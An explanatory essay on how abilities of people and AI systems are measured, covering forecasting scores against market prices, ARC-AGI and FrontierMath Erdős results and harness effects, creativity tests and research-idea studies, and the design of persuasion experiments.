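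A useful warning can worsen a forecaster's accuracy score. If she gives a 90% chance of a flood and the town responds by building a barrier that prevents it, her Brier score for that forecast is 0.81, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, even though her warning may have been very valuable.

A *conditional forecast* deals with part of this problem. It gives the chance of a flood if the town builds no barrier, and is scored only if the town doesn't build one. This leaves fewer forecasts to score, and those can mislead. Towns that build nothing may be those least likely to flood, so a low chance of flooding among them doesn't show that barriers are useless. Anyone deciding whether to build needs to know what effect a barrier would have, but nobody can observe the same town both with and without one.

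AI systems' accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and were working on a better test.

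### Being right where others are wrong

Average accuracy can also give a good score to a forecaster who adds nothing. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, so copying a good price would produce a respectable score. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. This makes the score poor evidence of the model's own ability, though it doesn't prove copying, since good independent forecasts would also be close to good prices.

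Dominus therefore compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was slightly more up to date than the price the forecasters had seen. Significantly worse results than the market's came from 442 of the entries. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index when they weren't given the price and 68.1 when they were. They would have done better by copying the price, which would have scored 70.9. Comparing forecasts with the market price is a simple version of the discount for starting advantages, because it subtracts what the forecaster was given.

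Investors make money only where the price is wrong, so a forecaster who always agrees with the market is useless to them, however accurate. Someone who bet on the Iowa Democrat at Polymarket's 43% would have more than doubled their money. Good Judgment makes a similar case using the Financial Times's test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. Their Brier score on that question beat the market's by less than 0.01, and under a logarithmic score they would have risked an infinite penalty if there had been no cut.

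Being right where others are wrong is not obviously a better measure of intelligence than average accuracy, though it matters more for some purposes. If everyone else improves, a forecaster's advantage over them disappears, even though she forecasts as well as ever. People who disagree with the market at random will also sometimes be spectacularly right, so testers still need a long record to tell insight from luck. Even a proven advantage matters less to a town planning its flood defences than to an investor, because the town needs the most accurate forecast whether or not others already agree with it.

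## Problem solving, measured by novelty

A forecaster who copies the market price can get a good score without adding anything, and so can a problem solver who copies a known answer. People who test problem solving try to prevent this by requiring novelty, which can mean that the problem is new to the solver or that the solution is new to everyone. A child who works out unaided that she can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on has solved a problem that was new to her, but mathematicians have known the method for centuries.

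Whether a solution is new to the solver is usually what matters in judging the solver. If two mathematicians independently find the same proof and one publishes a day earlier, only the earlier proof is new to everyone, though both may have taken the same ability. Newness to everyone matters more to people who want to use the result, and it doesn't guarantee that the problem was hard. Almost certainly, nobody has ever calculated the product of two randomly chosen 50-digit numbers, but any laptop can do so by a standard method.

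### Telling reasoning from recall

A correct answer to a well-known riddle could come from reasoning or from memory. *On the Measure of Intelligence* relates this difference to the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between *fluid* intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised* intelligence, the skills and knowledge a person already has. Testing fluid intelligence requires problems that the solver hasn't seen before.

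One way to get novel problems is to keep them secret, so that nobody can memorise the answers. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, uses several hundred unpublished problems in the main part of its FrontierMath test. The First Proof project collects problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but haven't published, so the testers know that every problem has a solution.

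Keeping tasks secret doesn't help much if they closely resemble published ones, so testers also try to make each task different from the others. The test for similarity in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI, is whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If each solution takes 1,000 lines and one 1,000-line program can solve both games, the games are probably too alike.

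Testers can also choose tasks that need little knowledge, as Chollet recommends. The designers of the ARC-AGI-3 games avoid even pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of tests that began with Chollet's 2019 ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and describes all three in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

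In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The same unstated rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds on average. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds. The foundation tried its tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve all of them.

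ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square, but must find out what these controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. A typical person might not be able to complete them all.

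The score depends on how many actions the AI agent needs. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who finished that level, by the agent's number and squares the result. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent needing twice the baseline number of actions therefore gets only 25% of the credit, and that thinking between actions doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more, but an agent can still score higher than another that finished more levels. In a game with five levels, an agent that finishes all of them with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%.

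AI scores on the two older tests rose quickly after a slow start. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. The winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which tightly limited computing power, scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026.

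On ARC-AGI-3, the change took about six months:

| Date | Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Official ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9% |

A much simpler program had scored 12.58% in a preview contest in summer 2025 by learning which actions would change the picture and trying those. It played only three hidden games, so its score isn't comparable with the later ones.

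### One model, two scores

Both of Astra's scores are from 3 September 2026 and appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They were obtained with different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model receives and keeps. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses long conversations to fit the model's input limit.

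These features mattered more than the model's reasoning effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the model's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's official score as 7.8%. Tripling that would produce about 23%, far below Astra's result, so better memory alone is unlikely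 to explain Astra's success.

A score therefore measures an agent together with its tools, and neither of Astra's scores is the "real" one. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different set-ups. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparisons with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A prospective buyer should also care about the version with its memory intact.

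Other tools contain part of the solution. The foundation has published a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. In a less extreme case, researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Keeping one's reasoning helps with almost any task, so the jump in Astra's score is less suspicious than the jump with the Duke harness.

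Astra solved the games in fewer actions than people, but at a higher cost. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks.

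### Open problems in mathematics

A solution to an open problem is new to everyone, because nobody has solved the problem before. AI systems solved several open problems in mathematics in 2026, but their developers usually announced successes without reporting failures, so outsiders couldn't calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom set out to measure one for Epoch AI in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The problems come from the many hundreds posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom lists on a website he runs. In August 2026, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found them.

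Each AI model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no human help and no internet access, though it can consult an offline collection of mathematics papers. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, including failed attempts.

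Astra also solved a third problem in the same run, but it didn't count because it cost $405. This was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is big enough.

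Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes extra attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five conjectures and the overall cost to more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. These solutions show that AI can solve many more of the problems than the 3% might suggest, but they don't give a new success rate, because nobody outside knows how many attempts they took.

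The test also does not measure the ability to find good questions. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is the harder part.

### Problems seen in training

AI developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, which may include a test's questions and answers. Researchers call this *contamination*. Open problems avoid the simplest kind, since no model can have memorised a solution that didn't exist when it was trained. Once somebody publishes a solution, though, later models may have trained on it. Epoch AI says that no model it had tested by late October had training data recent enough to include any of the solutions. For later models, it can remove the conjectures solved before their training data ended and compare all models on the rest.

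However, the remaining set would be unfair to earlier models. It would exclude every conjecture Astra had solved, so Astra would score zero on it. A newer model would need to solve only one of the remaining conjectures to look better.

Keeping test tasks hidden doesn't prevent a model from training on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, check the answers by computer, and train a model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, and a hidden puzzle will probably resemble some of them. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids only as numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours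 those numbers stand for in ARC. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, some of which is public, but it doesn't show how much that training improved the score.

Suppose a pupil practises on a thousand number series and then takes a test made up of new ones. Her test score shows that she can solve series she has never seen, but it is much weaker evidence that she could handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. Intensive training on one type of item therefore removes some, but not all, of a task's novelty. Chollet's formula would count the practice as experience and give her a lower score because of it.

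The foundation tried to limit this in ARC-AGI-3 by publishing only 25 games and making the hidden ones different and harder. It also aims to report official scores only for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. But developers train their models in private, and ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't describe the model's training, so the rapid rise in scores could reflect general improvement, practice on similar games, or both. The 55 hidden games that the foundation uses for commercial models pass through the developers' systems during testing, which creates a small risk of leaks. The foundation keeps another 55 under tighter control for its competition. A similar score on those would be stronger evidence that Astra can handle games it hasn't practised.

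### Grading degrees of novelty

A count of solved open problems treats them all as equally new. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. Others were famous problems on which mathematicians had written many papers, such as how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane.

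Epoch AI sorts the problems in a separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Testers could also look at how long a problem had been open or how many experts had tried it. These are reasonable signs that a problem is hard for people, but less reliable signs that the solution contains a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that an overlooked small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem.

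Judging the idea itself takes experts, and even they may find it hard to say how many different ideas a set of solutions contains. Astra disproved problem 74 in six separate attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought these contained three different arguments, though they call the question subtle and subjective. First Proof judged solutions more closely, with thirty expert referees reviewing 39 AI solutions for novelty as well as correctness. Their grades are more informative than a pass or fail, but referees have to repeat the work for every new system.

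Contamination is also a problem here, though a milder one. Adamczewski and Bloom see a spectrum between reproducing a published proof, which shows only recall, and combining known results in a way nobody had thought of, as human mathematicians often do in legitimate research. It can be hard to tell where a model's solution lies on this spectrum. Almost no human proof would count as novel if every part of it had to be new.

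### Flawed problems and wrong solutions

A low score can reflect flaws in the test. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two items from FrontierMath: Open Problems because the programs checking answers couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the collection has no solution of the kind the test requires, so the highest possible score may be as low as 60%. The Erdős test avoids this limitation because disproving a false conjecture counts as a solution.

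Translating a problem into a form that a computer can check introduces other difficulties. One Erdős problem refers to the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several technical meanings. An AI system proved the claim under one meaning and disproved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. A single result can also count several times towards a score. One problem asks how many colours it takes to paint an infinite plane so that no two points of the same colour are exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the Erdős test includes a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 6 would settle all three and could add more than four percentage points to a model's score.

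Novelty matters only if the solution works. Wrong proofs far outnumber right ones, and most wrong proofs have never been written down, so a test that rewarded novelty alone would reward mistakes. In the Erdős test, a proof earns credit only after a program called Comparator confirms that it is valid, proves the original statement, and adds no extra assumptions.

This strictness means that a model with the right idea scores the same as a model with no idea if it can't express the idea in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved the problem about distances in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI reports that a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model that had to do the same would probably run out of money and score zero.

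Human referees can be more forgiving. In First Proof, they could ask for minor or major revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it, since a mistake may be easy to fix and the idea may still be useful. But until someone fixes the proof, the problem is still unsolved, and any result that relies on the proof may be false.

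## Artefact generation, measured by creativity

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, but no program can confirm that a poem, a chair design or an idea for an experiment is good, because many different answers may be good and sensible people disagree about which ones are. Anyone who scores artefacts has to judge both whether they are new and whether they are good. Both judgements are needed because random notes on a piano will probably make a new tune but not a good one, and a photocopy of an excellent poem is good but not new.

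### What counts as creative

Most researchers define creativity as producing things that are both new and valuable. *Computational Creativity and Music Generation Systems* describes an analysis of more than 200 definitions, whose criteria fell into two main groups, novelty and value. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* gives a convincing forgery of the Mona Lisa as an example of talent without originality. The requirement of value excludes what *The Language of Creativity* calls "original nonsense".

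The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. As with solved problems, newness to the maker is usually the better evidence of ability. It can be hard to establish, because a songwriter may unknowingly reproduce a tune she heard years ago. A US court decided in 1976 that George Harrison had done this with "My Sweet Lord".

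Some researchers add a third requirement. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton borrows one from patent law in *Taking the U S Patent Office Criteria Seriously*. To earn a US patent, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to people who know the field. A garden hose 10 centimetres longer than any on sale would be new and useful, but few people would call it creative.

Turning the definition into a number requires a rule for combining newness and value. If a tester rates both from 0 to 1 and takes the average, a completely new but worthless song scores 0.5. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean instead, which for two ratings is:

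Creativity = newness^w × value^(1 − w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two ratings, a worthless song scores zero however new it is. With equal weights, a song rated 0.9 for newness and 0.4 for value scores 0.6, the same as a song rated 0.6 for both. The first song scores 0.71 and ranks above the second if w rises to 0.7, but scores 0.51 and ranks below it if w falls to 0.3. An advertising agency and an experimental theatre might reasonably choose different weights.

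### Counting unusual uses

The *alternative uses task* tests *divergent thinking*, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. Testers name an everyday object and ask for unusual things to do with it. In *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought*, adolescents had three minutes to think of uses for a sheet of newspaper and another three for a metal spoon. Raters threw out ordinary uses, such as reading the newspaper, and implausible ones, such as using it to fly. The number of answers left is the person's *fluency*. The raters also sorted the remaining answers into broad categories, and the number of categories is the person's *flexibility*. Someone who would use a newspaper to polish windows, mop up a spill and make a hat gets 3 for fluency but 2 for flexibility, because polishing and mopping both count as cleaning.

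Neither number is a good measure of how original the ideas were. *Intact microstructure of the right corticostriatal pathway predicts creative ability* measured originality with judges' ratings and a rarity score like the one in Woolley's brainstorming test. A rarity score depends on who else takes the test. Judges' ratings can have the same problem. According to The Psychologist, a very creative answer may earn extra points among dull ones and score lower among other creative answers. Experience also affects scores, since a bricklayer has probably seen uses for bricks that would never occur to an accountant.

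The scores from this one test may not correlate with each other. In *Creative ways to well-being*, the correlation between fluency and originality was .00, so people who listed many uses were no more original than people who listed few. A single total would not distinguish fluency from originality.

### Measuring the distance between words

The *divergent association task* does not use human raters. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, asked 8,914 people to name ten words as different from each other as possible. Their program represents each word as a list of numbers based on which other words tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts, so the program places them closer together than "cat" and "thimble".

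The score is 100 times the average distance between the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs. In a simplified example with three words, the distances are 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.9 for cat and thimble, and 0.85 for dog and thimble. The average is 0.65, so the score is 65.

Olson and colleagues argue that this quick test may be at least as reliable as older tests of verbal creativity. But Olson warned in Popular Science's *Can a viral psychology test show how creative you are?* that the test measures only a small part of creativity. The score does not depend on whether the words are useful.

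That omission matters a great deal for machines. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a program pick nouns at random from a dictionary database, and no family of language models they tested scored higher. Most model families did better when the researchers named the test and told them to maximise the score, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the test. The test may work better for people because they rarely answer by drawing words from a dictionary at random.

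Nakajima and colleagues therefore wrote a version with a cue word. The ten words must differ from each other but still relate to the cue. For the cue "unity", for example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model qualifies if its words are, on average, closer to the cues than random words would be. Qualifying models are then compared on how far apart their words are. Smaller models generally scored as more creative than larger ones, whose words fitted the cues better but varied less.

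A weakness of this ranking is that every model met the minimum fit to the cue, so a closer fit did not improve a model's rank. Some of the small models might have failed a higher minimum. Nakajima and colleagues also plot fit against variety, and on that plot no model family is best at both.

Even among people's answers, distance measures novelty better than creativity. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* compared computed distances with human ratings on a task in which people respond to a noun with a verb. The distances correlated almost perfectly with ratings of novelty but only moderately with ratings of creativity.

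### Asking expert judges

The psychologist Teresa Amabile relied instead on the judgement of people who know the field. In her *consensual assessment technique*, everyone makes the same kind of thing from the same materials, such as a collage from a box of coloured paper. Several experienced judges then rate the results for creativity, without being given a definition of it. They work alone and in different random orders, and they compare the results with each other instead of with great art. The researcher averages the ratings if they agree well enough, but otherwise they are of little use.

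How much judges agree varies a lot with what they are judging. The three judges in *Intact microstructure of the right corticostriatal pathway predicts creative ability* rated short answers about everyday objects, and their agreement was between 0.74 and 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Research ideas are much harder to agree on. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) split each idea's expert reviewers into two halves and checked whether the second half agreed with the first about which ideas were best and worst. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of papers at two AI conferences agreed 66% and 71.9% of the time.

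With agreement that low, we can learn little about a single idea from its score. Averages over a hundred reviews can still show a difference between two groups of ideas, because much of the disagreement cancels out.

Judges with the same training may agree because they share a taste, so high agreement doesn't prove good judgement. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' ratings of some creative texts with GPT-4's. GPT-4's ratings were more consistent with each other than the experts' were, but they matched the experts' ratings less well. A tester who replaced the experts with GPT-4 would get more consistent scores but wouldn't know whether they were better.

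### People and language models

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also compared people and language models on the divergent association task, using lists from 100,000 people and 500 lists from each model. Several models scored higher than the average person. GPT-4's average was higher than 72% of the human scores when the researchers raised its *temperature*, a setting that makes word choice more random. However, no model reached the average for the top half of people, which only about a fifth of people would reach if scores follow a bell curve. The newest models in the comparison date from June 2025.

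GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the same task in Chen and Ding's *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023). Contradictions like this are common in the field, and *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes them mainly to differences in method. For example, GPT-4 scored higher when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues simply told it to choose words with varied origins.

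They also compared models' writing with human writing, again by measuring how far apart the words were in meaning. People scored higher than GPT-4 on haiku and film synopses. These writers were probably more skilled than the general public, which could explain their scores. But they may have scored higher on haiku because they followed the tradition of using images from nature less strictly than the models did. A poem that ignores this tradition can use words that are further apart in meaning and score higher, whether or not it is better.

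GPT-4 beat the older GPT-3.5 at both word lists and writing, which Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues take as support for the word test. But both scores measure semantic distance, so a model that favours unrelated words could do well on both without writing well. Human judgement is a more independent check. In another study that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite, language models' stories passed a test of creative writing three to ten times less often than professional writers' stories.

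### Research ideas before and after somebody tries them

A research idea allows a stricter test of value than a poem does, because somebody can carry it out. Si and colleagues began by comparing human and AI ideas that nobody had yet carried out. They paid 49 researchers $300 each to write one idea for a better way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as coding or factual accuracy. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed 4,000 ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide whether a human or the AI had written them. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones.

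The 79 expert reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be chance. Feasibility also mattered little to the reviewers, whose overall scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with their feasibility scores, compared with 0.85 for excitement.

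The comparison was also uneven, because it set AI ideas selected from thousands against a fairly ordinary idea from each expert. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought up their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked their ideas at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The imbalance might not matter to a laboratory short of ideas, since AI can produce thousands cheaply, but it matters to anyone comparing the abilities of AI and experts.

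In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose their preferred topics but were assigned ideas at random. Each spent about 100 hours running experiments and writing a short paper, and could change details of the idea but not its central method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

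| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. Human ideas ended up ahead on each, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. Treating all 181 reviews as separate data points makes the lead statistically significant on every measure except novelty. That result deserves little weight, because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether people or AI produce better ideas.

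Reviewers scored the AI ideas a whole point lower for novelty after the ideas were carried out, even though carrying out an idea cannot make it less new. Some of the first reviewers were probably responding to how new an idea sounded. They also had to guess whether it would work, and several wrote that their score assumed it would. The later reviewers could see the results, along with flaws such as missing comparisons with existing methods.

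Some AI ideas were also too ambitious to carry out in three months. One involved recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher assigned that idea had a language model do the rating instead, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for it. Researchers replaced human raters in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving those six out did not change the main result.

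People also spent longer on the human ideas, an average of 113 hours compared with 94 for the AI ideas. That could have helped the human ideas, though reviewers rated code quality the same in both groups. A bigger limitation is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so neither experiment shows how good current models' ideas are.

The most awkward finding for testers is that an idea's score on paper was mostly a poor guide to its score after it was tried. If experts can't reliably identify good ideas in their own field by reading them, a panel's rating of an untried design or business plan is weak evidence of its value.

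### One good work or a varied body of work

A judge who reads one idea at a time cannot tell how often the same maker has repeated it. In the first experiment, the AI system produced 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct, even though the instructions listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked for no repeats. The exact number depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same. Generating more ideas mostly produced more duplicates.

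The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie proposed criteria that judge a program by its whole output. People first rate how typical each item is of its kind and how good it is. The tester also lists the *inspiring set*, the existing works that guided the program's design. The criteria are mostly averages and proportions, such as the share of items that are good, the share that are good but untypical, and the share that are not copies of works in the inspiring set.

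Suppose a programmer studies 50 limericks and writes a program that produces 200. Readers rate 40 as good, but 30 of those are copies of the originals. Of the 10 good new ones, 4 are unlike ordinary limericks. So 20% of the output is good, 5% is good and new, and 2% is good, new and unusual. Ritchie lets the tester decide how high each figure should be. His criteria are hard to apply to a language model because its inspiring set is arguably all of its training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

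*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) applies a similar approach to research. It compares the spread of language models' ideas with the spread of ideas in papers by people, so a model could fall short even if each of its ideas looked fine alone.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that models often repeated words from one list to the next. "Ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists, and "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it compares many lists from one model with lists from 100,000 different people. One person who took the test 500 times would probably repeat some words too, though they could remember their earlier lists and avoid those words, whereas the model starts afresh each time. Raising GPT-4's temperature made it repeat itself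 less.

The comparison is fairer as a warning about what could happen when many people consult the same model. Each songwriter who asks for an idea might get one that is new to her and better than her own, which would raise the ratings of individual songs even as the songs became more alike. Repetition by a model working alone is only indirect evidence of this, since people choose among a model's suggestions and rewrite them. A direct test would be to give AI help to a random half of a group of writers, then measure the quality of each piece and how much the pieces resemble each other.

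### Test scores, achievement and changing taste

Tests of divergent thinking, such as listing uses for a brick, are only interesting if scores are related to creative work such as writing novels or designing bridges. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* cites evidence that people who do well on these tests also tend to achieve more in creative work. That makes the tests useful, but a three-minute test leaves out most of what a novel takes, including knowledge of the form, the judgement to discard bad chapters, and years of persistence. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* notes that different measures of creativity do not correlate strongly with each other, so the tests aren't interchangeable.

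Evidence from people may also not apply to machines. A program that picks random nouns gets an excellent score on the divergent association task, but it cannot write a novel.

Achievement is a matter of opinion, and opinions change. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly during his lifetime, and critics came to regard it as a great novel only decades after his death. A panel of judges in 1851 and another in 1951 would probably have given the book different scores, although the book and the ability behind it were the same. The definition that *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* traces to the psychologist Morris Stein allows for such changes because it requires only that some group accept the work as useful or satisfying at some point in time. But by that standard, no one can be sure that an ignored work is uncreative, because a later group may accept it.

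*Intelligence and Creativity* discusses the objection that the usual definition of creativity captures only achievements that somebody has already recognised. Researchers could instead study how people come up with ideas, whether or not anyone admires the result. That would be fairer to a neglected novelist, but it would no longer measure whether people succeed in making something of value.

Testers can prevent changes in fashion from favouring one maker over another by having the same judges rate all the works in the same month. Comparing makers from different decades is harder, and requires judges from both periods to have rated some of the same works.

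## Influencing people, measured by effect

*Social influence* is a change that an agent causes in what other people believe or do. An attempt to influence people therefore succeeds only if somebody changes, whereas a song can be excellent even if nobody who hears it behaves differently. A score for influence has to leave out whatever people would have believed or done anyway.

### Estimating an effect

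Testers estimate what would have happened anyway by deciding at random who meets the persuader. Suppose 2,000 people join a study about a new tram line. A computer randomly assigns 1,000 of them to talk to a campaigner and the other 1,000, the *control group*, to chat about something unrelated. Everyone then rates their support for the tram from 0 to 100. If the average is 58 among the people who met the campaigner and 50 in the control group, her effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points.

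Comparing the same people before and after the conversation would be less reliable. If her listeners' support rose from 47 to 58 while the control group's rose from 47 to 50, perhaps because the first questionnaire made people think about trams, she would be credited with a gain of 11 points instead of 8. Comparing people who chose to hear her with people who stayed away would be even worse, since people who go to a talk about trams probably like them already.

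The estimate also requires many people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is about 2 points with 1,000 people in each group and about 7 points with 100. With 100 per group, a measured effect of 8 points would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from 1 to 15.

People who drop out can distort the result too. If the campaigner annoys her opponents so much that they leave before the final rating, average support among the rest will be higher even though nobody has changed their mind.

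### Comparing two persuaders

A campaigner who gains 12 points hasn't necessarily done better than one who gains 8. The first may have had an easier audience, since someone who already rates the tram at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points. His topic may have been one few people had thought about, which made their opinions easier to change. His audience may have given their ratings straight after the conversation and the second campaigner's a month later, or he may have spoken to people while the second sent them a leaflet.

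A fair comparison therefore keeps the audience, topic, time and channel the same. The simplest way is to assign each listener at random to one of the two campaigners and have both argue for the same thing in the same kind of conversation. Even then, the result applies only to persuasion without an opponent, and a campaigner who does well at that might do badly in a debate.

### Social intelligence

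Psychologists were interested in this ability long before anyone ran large persuasion trials. In *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike discussed how science could help select personnel, soon after psychologists and businessmen had worked together to classify soldiers for the US Army. *Social Intelligence* (Kihlstrom and Cantor, 2000) traces the psychometric study of the subject to Thorndike's division of intelligence into the abilities to understand and manage ideas, concrete objects, and people. Thorndike called the last ability *social intelligence*.

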